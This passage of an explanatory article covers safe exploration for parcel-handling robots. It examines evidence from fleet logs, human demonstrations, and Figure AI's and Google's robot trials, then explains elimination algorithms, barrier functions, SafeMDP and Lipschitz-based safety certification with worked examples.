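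The researchers then compared the method with their existing software in test cells that resemble Robin's workplaces, using a million picks for each. Missed picks fell by about 20%, from 22,310 (2.23%) to 18,015 (1.80%). With this many picks, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.04 percentage points.

Picks that lifted more than one parcel rose from 0.84% to 0.89%, about 500 more per million picks. Li and colleagues suggest that the better grip also made it easier to pick up a second parcel by accident. The success model had learned only from missed picks, so its training did not discourage this. The effect is small, but it shows how training against one failure can make another more common.

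Fleet logs contain real failures, including some that no programmer would think to put in a simulator. But they cover only the actions the fleet has taken and the results that a person or sensor has recorded. Suppose the arm in the example with ten handling settings, two of them harmful, had always used the same three. Its logs would contain nothing about the other seven, which would have a 93% chance of including at least one harmful setting.

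### Human demonstrations

A person can also show a robot what to do. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. This method, called imitation learning, doesn't need a reward or random exploration.

The Californian company Figure AI uses demonstrations to train its humanoid robots. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) reports that the company trained the original version of its Helix software on about 500 hours of teleoperation. One network interprets the scene and the task seven to nine times a second, and another sends commands to the joints 200 times a second. Helix-02, from January 2026, added a network for balance and walking, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement.

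Parcel work apparently needs much less data. Figure AI's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* claims that eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations can produce a working policy for handling packages. According to Figure AI's *Scaling Helix*, later versions turned the shipping label the right way for scanning about 95% of the time, up from about 70%. The robot also learned from the demonstrations to pat plastic mailers flat so their barcodes were easier to read. These are the company's own figures.

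Demonstrations contain few failures, especially when developers select the best demonstrations. A person who knows that a thin bag tears easily will hold it gently, so the recordings show gentle handling but no torn bags. The network may not learn which features of the bag called for a gentle grip. A robot that fumbles a box can also end up in a state that no demonstrator was in. To cover such states, developers can record people recovering from mistakes, or have a person take over when the robot struggles.

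A robot can also depart from its demonstrations by moving faster than the people who trained it, as in the "sport mode" that Figure AI describes. Following the same path 20% faster takes 44% more acceleration, so the parcel pulls harder on the grip. If nobody demonstrated the task at that speed, the data don't show whether the grip will hold.

### Figure's parcel run and planned deployments

On 13 May 2026, Figure livestreamed several of its robots working an eight-hour shift. The robots had to find the barcode on each small package and place the package barcode-down on a conveyor. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed that the robots worked without human control and about as fast as people, who take roughly three seconds per package.

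The company then kept the test going and claimed more than 28,000 packages in the first 24 hours, according to Fox News. The techAU article *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* describes a later stage.

TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* mentions nearly 40 hours with no reported failures. "Failure" probably meant an error that stopped the work, because viewers could see smaller mistakes. According to techAU, the robots sometimes misjudged a grip or dropped a plastic bag. Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* reports that, early in the stream, one robot let a box pass the wrong way up.

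The test took place in Figure's own building, on a conveyor that carried the packages back to the start. This allowed a long run without a huge stock of packages, but the robots kept handling the same ones. No customers received the packages, so none could report damaged contents. At one point, an employee stepped within reach of a working robot to put a name tag on it. techAU took this as a sign that the company was confident in its safety systems. That may be right, but one approach without incident is very weak evidence that approaching the robot is safe.

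Figure also held a ten-hour contest between people and its robots. InfoCity's *Человекоподобные роботы Figure AI отработали более суток в режиме непрерывной автономности* (2026) reports that the human side sorted 12,926 packages, while three robots taking turns sorted 12,757. The Bulgarian report *Човекът срещу робота* (2026) gives slightly lower totals and almost the same margin.

The human side took a 30-minute lunch break and two 10-minute breaks. If these fell within the ten hours, the people took about 2.55 seconds per package while working, compared with 2.82 for the robots. The robots nearly matched the human total because they didn't stop. The totals don't show how many packages each side dropped or damaged.

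Fox News notes that businesses will want independent evidence, including on how often the robots fail and how well they work in messier conditions. Commercial trials could provide some of this evidence. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes an agreement between GXO, a logistics company, and Apptronik, which makes a humanoid robot called Apollo. From 2027, the companies will test Apollo in working warehouses on jobs that include picking, packing and sorting. They plan to introduce up to 1,000 of the robots over four years, but only if the trials meet agreed targets for performance, safety and operations. Others could also use the safety results if the companies published them.

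### Reinforcement learning on physical robots

During reinforcement learning, a physical robot can try new actions and observe the real results. It can discover failures that are missing from the simulator, the logs and the demonstrations, but it may cause harm in the process.

Google ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, though with rubbish instead of parcels. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet of 23 wheeled robots, each with one arm and a two-fingered gripper, that sorted waste in three office buildings. The robots had to find items that people had put in the wrong bin and move them to the right one. The researchers collected 9,527 hours of robot experience over two years.

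A robot moving at random would almost never complete this task, so it would almost never receive a reward. The researchers therefore began with a handwritten program that grasped an object about 20% of the time, and used it to collect data in a simulator and on real robots. They also defined 15 tasks of increasing difficulty, from grasping any object to sorting one correctly. Practice at the easy tasks produced occasional successes at the harder ones, which the system could then learn from.

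Most of the physical practice happened in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots worked at 20 waste stations. The classrooms produced 540,000 episodes in four months, compared with 32,500 from the office buildings. The researchers trained a new policy on all the data gathered so far after each week or so of collection, so even a robot learning by trial and error didn't change its policy after each mistake.

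Several limits protected the robots and their surroundings. The arm could reach only into a box-shaped space around the waste trays. A controller used a map built from the robot's depth sensors to stop each movement before any part except the fingers would hit a mapped obstacle. All movement also stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object.

Together, these limits form a partial hazard map. People can write them without knowing which objects the robot will handle, and they may be enough for rubbish, since it doesn't matter if rubbish gets dented. Fixed limits are harder to set for parcels. A 10-kilogram parcel pulls on the wrist with a force of about 98 newtons, so a robot with a fixed limit of 7 newtons could never lift it. Raising the limit to 100 newtons would allow the lift, but it would also let the arm press on a flimsy box with far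 more force than the box can take.

The final evaluation used 4,800 trials to compare versions of the system. The full version sorted 84% of the misplaced objects in the test scenes, while a version trained only in simulation sorted 67%, so the real data helped. The offices were harder than the tests. Early deployments in 2021 and 2022 reduced the weight of misplaced waste by about half, but the reduction fell to 39% when more people were in the buildings and the waste became more varied. Some office bins were overflowing, and some objects were too large for the gripper.

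CoPack is a more recent example of reinforcement learning on physical robots that handle actual parcels. It relied less on live practice than Google's system because the arms started with a policy already trained in simulation to stack. The arms continue to record collapses for training later versions.

### Which results include harm?

Most of these results measure success or speed. CoPack comes closest to measuring harm, because it counts collapses on real equipment. A parcel has collapsed if it has moved or tilted more than a set amount from where the arm put it. Many collapses probably break nothing, and a heavy parcel could crush the one below it without moving far enough to count.

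In the Amazon study, Li and colleagues count parcels that land outside the conveyor, which may be lost or broken, as missed picks. They don't give a separate figure for these parcels, so it's unclear whether the 20% reduction in missed picks means 20% less damage. The SUPSI results don't include any measure of harm. The only injuries Roveda and colleagues mention are the muscle and joint problems that people can get from sorting parcels by hand.

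Near misses are also absent from the main results. Each time one of Google's robots stopped at the 7-newton limit, its arm had pushed harder than its designers wanted. Counting these stops would be a natural way to count near misses, but the success rates that Herzog and colleagues report don't show how often they happened. For Figure's run, the public evidence of mishandling comes mainly from people who watched the stream.

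A policy can score better on the usual measures while damaging more parcels. Suppose one of the two harmful settings in the ten-setting example uses strong suction, which reduces missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80%. If the damaged parcels still reach the conveyor, they count as successes. Engineers who compared only missed picks would choose this setting, even though in every 1,000 lifts it avoids about four missed picks and damages about 100 parcels.

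## Can a robot find unsafe actions without ever taking one?

A robot that learns only from its own experience cannot find unsafe actions without taking one. If a harmful action looks exactly like a harmless one until the robot takes it, no learning method can tell the two apart beforehand. A robot that has to learn therefore needs either permission to do some harm or knowledge from outside its own trials.

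### Two warehouses that look the same

The arm with ten handling settings could work in either of two warehouses, which are identical except that setting 7 damages a parcel one time in ten in the first and never does in the second. Until the arm uses setting 7, its sensors produce the same readings with the same probabilities in both warehouses. Its choices depend only on those readings and perhaps on random numbers, so it is as likely to ever try setting 7 in the warehouse where the setting damages parcels as in the one where it is harmless.

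To be sure of never using a harmful setting, the arm would have to avoid setting 7 in both warehouses. The same reasoning applies to the other nine settings, so the arm would never lift anything.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, calculate the loss this causes. In their model, an agent faces a new situation in each of *T* rounds. It can abstain, which earns nothing, or commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Every situation is at a distance *T* from anything familiar. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and loses *LT* − 1 in a bad one, where *L* is how fast the reward falls with distance.

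Suppose *T* is 1,000 and *L* is 1. An agent that commits even once in the bad world loses 999, and an agent that never commits in the good world forgoes 1,000. The agent can't learn which world it is in by abstaining. If the two worlds are equally likely, it loses at least about 500 on average whatever it does, and the loss grows in proportion to *T*.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses a similar construction to argue for caution. For any event that has never happened, there is a possible world that matches every observation so far but gives no reward once the event occurs. An agent that judges actions by the worst world it still considers credible will avoid the event or leave the decision to a human mentor. This protects the agent from unknown harm but also keeps it from trying new actions that would have been safe.

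### Knowledge from outside

The robot can tell the two warehouses apart once someone gives it a relevant fact. Liaw and Plaut group earlier theoretical work by what it gives the learner. Some methods start with the exact safety limit. Others provide a fallback action known to be safe, often by a known margin, or a person to ask.

A little knowledge can be enough to judge which of two actions is safer without trying them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a person who knows only a little about tigers but can still see which of two options is safer. An engineer who has handled packaging can likewise guess that strong suction is riskier on thin film than on cardboard.

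*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The algorithm can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a class that a machine could learn under ordinary conditions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar result for environments where mistakes are permanent, by also letting the agent transfer what it learns between similar states. Many other methods also assume that similar states or actions are similarly safe. Both papers' results are mathematical and require a mentor who knows what is dangerous.

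The alternative is to accept some violations and keep their number small.

### Learning by elimination

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study a learner that knows nothing in advance about which actions are harmful. They concede that such a learner cannot avoid unsafe events during training, but say it can limit them.

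The learner receives a damage signal after every action, which is 1 if the action did damage and 0 if it did not. In the simplest version, where any chance of damage makes an action unsafe, the algorithm is short:

1. Put every action on a list of candidates.
2. Choose an action from the list and take it.
3. If the damage signal is 1, remove that action for good.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The algorithm never removes a harmless action, because harmless actions never produce a 1. It eventually removes every harmful action if the learner keeps trying all the actions left on the list.

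Suppose *M* of the *K* actions are harmful, and harmful action *a* does damage with probability μₐ each time the learner takes it. The number of uses up to and including the first damage averages 1/μₐ. Adding this up over the harmful actions limits the expected, or average, exposure:

expected exposure ≤ 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μ_M

In the example, *K* is 10, *M* is 2 and both harmful settings damage one parcel in ten. The arm therefore uses harmful settings 20 times on average before it has removed both. It damages exactly two parcels, because it drops each harmful setting the first time that setting damages a parcel. An arm that chose settings at random for 1,000 lifts would damage about 20 parcels and would keep damaging them afterwards.

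Castellano and colleagues also give a bound on how long the search takes:

expected detection time ≤ (1/(λμ_low)) · (*M* + (*K* − *M*) · log(*M* + 1))

Here μ_low is a lower limit on the damage probabilities of the harmful actions. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how evenly the learner explores. The learner must choose each action still on the list with probability at least λ divided by the length of the list. If it chooses uniformly at random, λ is 1.

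With a natural logarithm, the formula gives about 108 lifts for the example, but the true average is 140. At the start, the arm picks one of the two harmful settings with probability 0.2 and then does damage with probability 0.1, so the first damaged parcel takes 50 lifts on average. Nine settings then remain, one of them harmful, so the second damaged parcel takes another 90 lifts on average.

The error comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M* with a natural logarithm that is smaller than the sum. A base-2 logarithm is large enough and gives a bound of about 147. The mistake does not affect the exposure bound or the conclusion that the search takes a finite time on average. The length of a search also varies a good deal by chance, and about one search in twenty takes more than 340 lifts.

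The arm can do useful work during the search. If it uses its preferred remaining setting nine times out of ten and otherwise chooses at random from the list, λ is 0.1 and the limit on the detection time is ten times as high. But the expected exposure is still at most 20, and the arm still damages no more than two parcels.

Finding harmful actions this way is easier than finding the best one. One damaged parcel proves that a setting can cause harm, but distinguishing a 97% success rate from a 98% one takes many lifts. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) point out in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, an earlier version of the work, that a learner searching for the best action has to keep trying inferior ones, so the number of those trials grows without limit.

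### What the operator still doesn't know

The operator of a real arm couldn't calculate the figure of 20 in advance, because it depends on damage probabilities that nobody knows yet. The 2020 paper acknowledges this drawback. If the harmful settings damaged one parcel in 10,000, the expected exposure would be 20,000 lifts, although the arm would still damage only two parcels.

It may also be unclear when the arm can stop searching. If exactly two settings are known to be harmful, it can stop after the second damaged parcel. If the number is unknown, a setting that has done no damage may still be harmful. A setting that damages one parcel in ten has about a 5% chance of completing 28 or 29 lifts without damage, so each remaining setting would need about that many clean lifts for us to be fairly confident that it is safe. This calculation requires some idea of the lowest damage rate worth worrying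 about.

*Engineering Safer Machine Learning* (Swanson School of Engineering, 2023), a university announcement of the research, describes the method as learning safe actions "with complete confidence". This is true only of what the list will eventually contain, not of the list on any particular day or the training that produces it.

The number of damaged parcels also grows with the number of harmful actions. With ten settings and one kind of parcel, the robot damages two parcels. If there were 500 kinds of parcel, each with two harmful settings, it would damage 1,000. A real arm can also vary its contact point and angle continuously, so it may never make exactly the same pick twice. Removing one pick from the list would then achieve very little. Elimination works well only if somebody can group the actions and parcels into a manageable number of types that behave alike.

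### When some damage is tolerable

If no setting is perfect, the simple algorithm eventually discards them all, because even a setting that damages one parcel in 100,000 will damage one if it is used long enough.

The relaxed version of the algorithm allows damage up to a chosen rate. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, a method Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each use of a setting, the test compares how well two damage rates fit that setting's record so far: the highest rate the operator will tolerate and a lower rate that is clearly acceptable.

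Suppose these rates are 2% and 1%. Each damaged parcel is twice as likely under the higher rate, so it doubles the ratio. Each clean lift multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.99, which reduces it by about 1%. If the arm discards a setting when the ratio reaches 20, a setting that damages at most 1% of parcels has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded.

This protection means that more parcels get damaged. The arm must damage at least five before it can reject a setting, since four doublings only bring the ratio to 16. If a setting damages one parcel in ten, the arm will use it for roughly 50 to 60 lifts and damage five or six parcels before rejecting it, compared with ten lifts and one parcel under the strict rule. The test gives no guarantee either way for settings that damage between 1% and 2% of parcels.

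An operator can speed up rejection by lowering the threshold of 20 or moving the two rates further apart. Castellano and colleagues tested such choices in a simulation of 1,000 actions with damage rates spread between 0% and 20%, where anything above 10% counted as unsafe. Requiring less evidence before rejecting an action reduced exposure to unsafe actions but also made the learner discard more of the safe ones. For parcels, losing a few good settings may not matter much if others work equally well.

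### Mistakes that do harm several steps later

Each lift in the example is independent of the others. But when an arm swings a box towards a steel post, the mistake may come several actions before the collision, so the damage signal arrives too late to show directly which action was the mistake.

Castellano and colleagues deal with this by keeping a separate record of safety, which they call a barrier function. For every combination of a state *s* and an action *a*, the value *B*(*s*, *a*) is either 0 or minus infinity. Minus infinity means that some risk of damage remains after this action however well the robot behaves later. All the values start at 0. After each action, the learner applies the update

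*B*(*s*, *a*) ← *B*(*s*, *a*) + log(1 − *d*) + max *B*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *d* is the damage signal, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum covers every action *a′* available there. Without damage, log(1 − *d*) is 0 and changes nothing. With damage, it is minus infinity, and the combination stays unsafe permanently.

The last term passes the penalty back to earlier actions. Suppose the gripper is 30 centimetres from the post and moving too fast to stop, so every available action ends in a collision. Once the learner has seen each of them fail, all the values in that state are minus infinity, and so is their maximum. The next time an action leads into that state, such as speeding up when the gripper is slightly further from the post, the update sets that action's value to minus infinity too.

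The barrier function *B* does not depend on the reward, so engineers can change the reward without the robot relearning which combinations are unsafe. A learner can estimate rewards in the usual way and add *B* to the estimate. This leaves the estimates for safe actions unchanged and rules out unsafe actions regardless of their reward. With only a penalty of 20 for a crushed box, a policy might still crush an occasional box if the extra speed earned enough reward.

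Longer delays make the search slower. The bound on the expected number of samples is

(*L* + 1) · (*N*/ρ) · log(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the number of state-action combinations and ρ is the smallest probability of any transition that can happen at all. The lag *L* is the largest number of steps the learner may have to wait before an unsafe action reveals itself through damage. The logarithm again needs base 2. With 10,000 combinations, a ρ of 0.01 and a lag of 3, the bound is about 53 million samples. At one per second, that would take about 20 months. The researchers describe the bound as loose, so the actual number could be far lower. They apply the same limit to the expected exposure, which makes it a weak promise about harm.

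The proof also assumes that the learner can try any action in any state at any time. A simulator allows this, and it can stop a fast swing just before the arm reaches the post. To try an action at 2 metres per second and 30 centimetres from the post, a physical arm must first get into that state, and from there it can't avoid a collision.

Delayed harm is even harder to learn from if the state doesn't record the mistake. If a glass cracks inside an intact box, the camera images look the same as for a good box. A customer's complaint would mark delivering the box as unsafe, and that label would spread back to every action that leads to a delivery, so the arm would eventually stop handling good boxes too.

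### A simulated robot learns where the walls are

Castellano and colleagues tested the barrier on a simulated robot that moves at half a metre per second through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot chooses a new heading every half second, and touching the obstacle or an outer wall counts as damage. They divided the positions, headings and actions into 28,224 combinations.

The robot first learned the barrier over two million episodes, each from a random starting point. It then learned to reach a target in one corner, using only actions that the barrier allowed. In the reported tests, it reached the target in all 100 runs. A robot that used the same learning method without the barrier reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and in 49 of 100 again after 50,000. The robot with the barrier also usually took fewer steps, even though it kept further from the obstacle.

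The result suggests that learning safety first makes the later task easier, but the robot with the barrier also had two million more episodes of practice. Castellano and colleagues don't report how many of those extra episodes ended in a collision, which a warehouse operator would most want to know. Collisions in a simulator do no damage, so the experiment is better evidence for training a barrier in simulation than for training one on a real floor.

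When a robot takes a sequence of actions and some damage is tolerable, it can be given a damage budget. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) make the number of damage events still allowed part of the robot's state. An arm with a budget of two scuffed parcels might choose a fast but rough movement early in a run and rule it out once the budget is gone. Without that count, the policy would have to treat the same situation identically before and after the damage. Castellano and colleagues contrast this hard limit with common methods that restrict only average damage, which may permit an unbounded number of violations during training.

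### Damaged parcels and injured people

The mathematics is the same whether a damage signal of 1 means a torn parcel or a broken arm. Suppose the ten settings were ways of moving near a person, and two of them each injured somebody one time in ten. The algorithm would find both settings after exactly two injuries. No warehouse could accept that, though it might accept two torn parcels to get a working robot.

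One response is to trigger the signal with something less serious than an injury. An arm could rule out an action when it pushes too hard or comes too close to a person. Google's waste-sorting robots used a similar trigger, stopping when the force at the wrist passed 7 newtons. The arm would then learn mostly from near misses. This approach still accepts some violations, and it also relies on outside knowledge because somebody has to know beforehand which measurements warn of an injury.

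Elimination also leaves some risk. Suppose a harmful movement causes 50 near misses for every injury. The first incident would be an injury about 2% of the time, and finding two such movements would carry about a 4% chance of hurting somebody. Designers can lower that chance by using slow speeds and weak motors during training, or remove most of it by keeping people out of the cell. Elimination therefore seems suitable for damage that the operator can afford to pay for repeatedly, but not as the main protection for people.

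### Actions the robot cannot undo

Elimination also assumes that the arm can still lift after damaging a parcel. If a harmful action breaks the arm or wedges it against the frame, the first violation ends the search. Arms in a fleet could share what they learn, but two such actions would still disable two arms.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other and so can eventually recover from any mistake. Most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption, because they would break before much exploration had taken place.

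Their alternative is to allow only policies that keep the robot able to return home. They assume that somebody may recall the robot at any moment. An exploration policy has safety level δ if the robot then has a return policy that gets it home with probability at least δ. At a level of 0.98, the robot fails to get home at most 2% of the time.

The definition requires a single plan that gets the robot home with high enough probability across all the possibilities it considers. A way home can exist without such a plan. For example, a mobile robot might drive through a one-way gate knowing that either the left or the right passage leads back, but not which one, and then choose the wrong passage. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their program therefore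 checks a stricter condition that is easier to compute, which keeps the guarantee but rejects some safe policies.

They tested the program in a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in one and couldn't explore further, so the cautious rover learned more. Measured by the reduction in uncertainty, it learned about 2.4 times as much about the terrain at a safety level of 0.98 and about 11 times as much at 0.70.

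The rover, however, started with height measurements from a camera in orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and could also measure nearby terrain from a distance. The guarantee depends on the model built from such data. A floor plan showing ramps and kerbs could provide similar information for a mobile warehouse robot, but there is no comparable data on how much suction will burst an unfamiliar bag.

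Exploration and safety conflict even when an agent has unlimited time to learn. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that an agent guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every environment must explore so persistently that it ends up destroyed or incapacitated in any environment where it can always find a way to be destroyed. An engineer who wants the robot to survive has to give up the guarantee that it will find the best policy in every environment.

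### How many clean trials prove that a hazard is rare?

A robot with a perfect record may simply not have met the hazard yet. If an action causes harm with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* independent trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 100 lifts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there had been no failures in the first 28,000 packages of Figure's livestream, the failure rate could still have been as high as about one in 9,300.

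An arm needs about three million lifts without a hazard to show, with the same confidence, that the hazard occurs no more than once in a million lifts. At one lift every four seconds, that takes 83 working weeks of 40 hours. If the hazard occurs once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million lifts. A fleet of 100 arms could complete the original three million in less than one working week, provided they all ran the same policy on a similar mix of parcels.

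The trials also have to resemble the robot's later work. Engineers learn little about other boxes from a million lifts of the same few hundred. Retraining the policy weakens the old evidence, since the new version may handle parcels differently. If engineers update an arm every week, it may never complete three million lifts under one policy.

These trials can cause the failures whose rate they are meant to measure. If the true failure rate is one in a million lifts, three million lifts will cause three failures on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. An operator can accept that if the failure is a torn parcel, but if it would be a crushed hand, the evidence has to come from a source other than these trials.

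## Can a robot extend what it knows to be safe, step by step?

A robot can extend what it knows to be safe if it starts somewhere safe, can measure how close it is to harm, and can rely on that measurement changing gradually from one state to the next. It takes a measurement, works out which nearby states must also be safe, moves to one of them and measures again. The safe set is the set of states and actions that the robot has good reason to treat as safe at a given moment.

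A robot arm that gradually expands a set of settings known to be safe may never damage a parcel, but only if somebody supplies the right knowledge beforehand. If the arm learns by elimination instead, it has to damage a parcel to find out that a setting is harmful.

### Raising the speed of an arm

Suppose a robot arm must learn how fast it can swing a certain kind of box. A sensor measures a safety margin, which stays at 0 or above as long as the suction cups hold the box. At 0.5 metres per second, the margin is 0.4. Engineers know that the margin changes by at most 2 for each additional metre per second.

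In the worst case, the margin would fall from 0.4 to 0 by the time the arm reached 0.7 metres per second, so all speeds up to 0.7 are safe. The robot swings its arm at 0.7 and measures a margin of 0.2, which certifies speeds up to 0.8. At 0.8 it measures a margin of 0.1, which certifies speeds up to 0.85.

The true limit in this example is 0.9. The margin actually falls by only 1 per metre per second, so each measurement halves the remaining gap. After six measurements, the certified speed is within 0.01 of the limit, and the arm has never exceeded it.

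The assumed maximum rate of change, here 2, is called a Lipschitz constant. If the engineers had set it too high, at 4, each measurement would have closed only a quarter of the gap, and the arm would have needed 13 measurements to get as close. If they had set it too low, at 0.5, the first measurement would have certified 1.3 metres per second as safe, and the arm could have thrown the box.

Sensor errors also slow the arm down. If each reading could be wrong by 0.05, the arm would have to subtract 0.05 from every reading, and might stop raising its speed as early as 0.8 metres per second.

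The arm can also miss safe speeds that lie beyond unsafe ones. Suppose a vibration shakes boxes loose between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second but dies away at 1.2. The arm will never discover that 1.2 is safe, because it can't certify the speeds in between.

### A can that bursts without warning

The method fails if the measured margin gives no warning of the harm. Suppose an arm squeezes a can while a camera measures how far the can's wall bends. Engineers allow 2 millimetres of bending, so the margin is 2 millimetres minus the bend. They also assume that each newton of force bends the wall by at most 0.04 millimetres.

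At 50 newtons the wall has bent by 1 millimetre, which leaves a margin of 1 millimetre and certifies forces up to 75 newtons. But this can has a weak seam that bursts at 60 newtons. The camera readings were accurate and the wall never bent faster than the engineers assumed, but the bend was unrelated to how close the seam was to bursting.

Engineers could look for another measurement that changes before the seam fails, such as strain along the seam. They could also burst cans in a laboratory and set a fixed force limit, but that would amount to a hazard map for one product.

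### Predictions with error bars

When engineers have only a rough idea of how a margin changes, they can use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values everywhere else from the measurements so far and gives each prediction an error bar. The error bars widen with distance from the measurements.

How quickly they widen depends on the length scale, which is roughly the distance over which one measurement is informative about another. Suppose the process has a length scale of 0.3 metres per second and, before any measurement, predicts a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The arm then measures a margin of exactly 0.4 at a speed of 0.5 metres per second.

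With error bars of two standard deviations each way, the process predicts a margin of 0.38 ± 0.32 at 0.6 metres per second. The lower end is 0.06, which is above 0, so the arm may try that speed. At 0.7 metres per second, it predicts 0.32 ± 0.60. The lower end is -0.28, so the arm first has to measure at a speed closer to those it has already tested.

A badly chosen length scale can remove this protection. With a length scale of 2 metres per second, the same measurement would give a prediction of 0.39 plus or minus 0.25 for a speed of 1 metre per second. The arm would treat that speed as safe even though the true limit is 0.9 metres per second.

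### SafeMDP and the way back

Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, combines a Gaussian process with a Lipschitz constant. The robot starts in a small set of safe states and repeats these steps:

1. Add every state that the measurements so far show to be safe.
2. Keep only the new states that the robot can reach safely and return from safely.
3. Among the states it has kept, find those where a good reading could certify something new.
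4. Go to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe route, and measure there.

In step 1, the robot adds a state *s* if some state *s′* already in the safe set satisfies

*l*(*s′*) − *L* · *d*(*s*, *s′*) ≥ *h*

where *l*(*s′*) is the lower end of the error bar at *s′*, *L* is the Lipschitz constant, *d*(*s*, *s′*) is the distance between the two states, and *h* is the lowest acceptable value. This is the calculation from the speed example, with the lower end of an error bar in place of an exact reading.

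Step 2 is the rule against getting stuck. It would stop an arm from reaching behind a large box if every movement from there would knock something over. The robot's way back may pass through states it has never visited, as long as it has already certified them as safe.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers choose, the robot never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, it needs only a finite number of measurements to find every state that it could safely reach and certify to within a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that actions always lead where the robot expects, that the starting states are safe, and that the designers have correctly bounded how irregular the safety function can be.

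SafeMDP was tested in a simulation built from real height measurements of Mars. The rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres, one metre at a time. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to be cautious. The rover didn't know the heights beforehand, and the area included a crater that it could enter but not leave.

SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return requirement soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version without the safety limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. A version that skipped step 3 stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

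The test used much narrower error bars than the proof requires. In the proof, they extend √β standard deviations each way, where

β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ)

Here *B* limits how irregular the safety function is, γ is the most information that *t* measurements can provide, and δ is the accepted probability of a mistake. With δ at 5% and γ at 1, the error bars for the first measurement would extend about 90 standard deviations. The researchers instead fixed β at 2, so the error bars extend about 1.4 standard deviations.

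The researchers explain that this choice aims for safety in each round because guaranteeing it over the whole run makes the rover very cautious. But small risks add up over a long run. If each of 525 rounds carried an independent 1% risk of a mistake, the rover would have only about a 0.5% chance of finishing without one. The result therefore shows that looser settings worked on this terrain, where the researchers had also tuned the Gaussian process.

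### Limits on where an action can lead

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) uses Lipschitz constants without a Gaussian process. The robot doesn't know where its actions lead, but it knows that similar actions from similar states have similar results.

Suppose an arm has made a movement once and recorded where it ended up, and could now make the same movement from a starting point 2 centimetres away. If the Lipschitz constant is 1.5, the new end point must lie within a circle of radius 3 centimetres around the old one. Another recorded movement gives another circle, and the end point must lie where the circles overlap. The arm may make the movement only if every point in the overlap is safe.

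If the constants are large enough and the same action in the same state always has the same result, the algorithm guarantees that the robot won't make a mistake, rather than only making one unlikely. Bıyık and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated navigation tasks.

One approach is to define a state as safe if the robot can get back from it to a known safe state, so nobody needs to measure a safety margin. This suits a robot whose main danger is getting stuck, but it doesn't protect parcels, because an arm that crushes a box can usually still return to its starting position.

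### Uncertain movement and unknown objects

If a wheel slips or a box slides further than expected, a real robot can miss the safe state it was heading for and end up in an unsafe one beside it.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) accounts for slips by checking every place where the robot might land. In the basic version of the method, the robot may aim for a new state only if every possible landing place is safe and it can eventually get back from each one despite further slips. The robot needs to know in advance how likely each result of a move is, but not which states are safe.

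They first tested this in simulation with a wheeled robot crossing a floor that had dangerous patches. The robot moved straight ahead only 35% of the time and otherwise veered diagonally left or right. In 80 runs on eight maps, it always reached its goal without entering a dangerous patch. They compared their method with GoOSE, a 2019 successor to SafeMDP that assumes each move takes the robot where it was meant to go. With GoOSE, the robot entered a dangerous patch in 65% of runs, even though they had modified GoOSE to check the next step and replan.

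Even with no violations in 80 runs, the true violation rate could be nearly 4%. The method did worse when the robot could stop anywhere instead of only at points on a grid. That version doesn't guarantee a way back, because the calculation would be too difficult. In 425 runs, it reached the goal in 70%, violated the safety limit in 7%, and did neither in 23%. GoOSE reached the goal in 42% and violated the limit in 50%.

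The researchers also let the robot become gradually less cautious whenever it ran out of places to explore. This increased successful runs from 299 to 376, but also violations from 29 to 42. They attribute the failures mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

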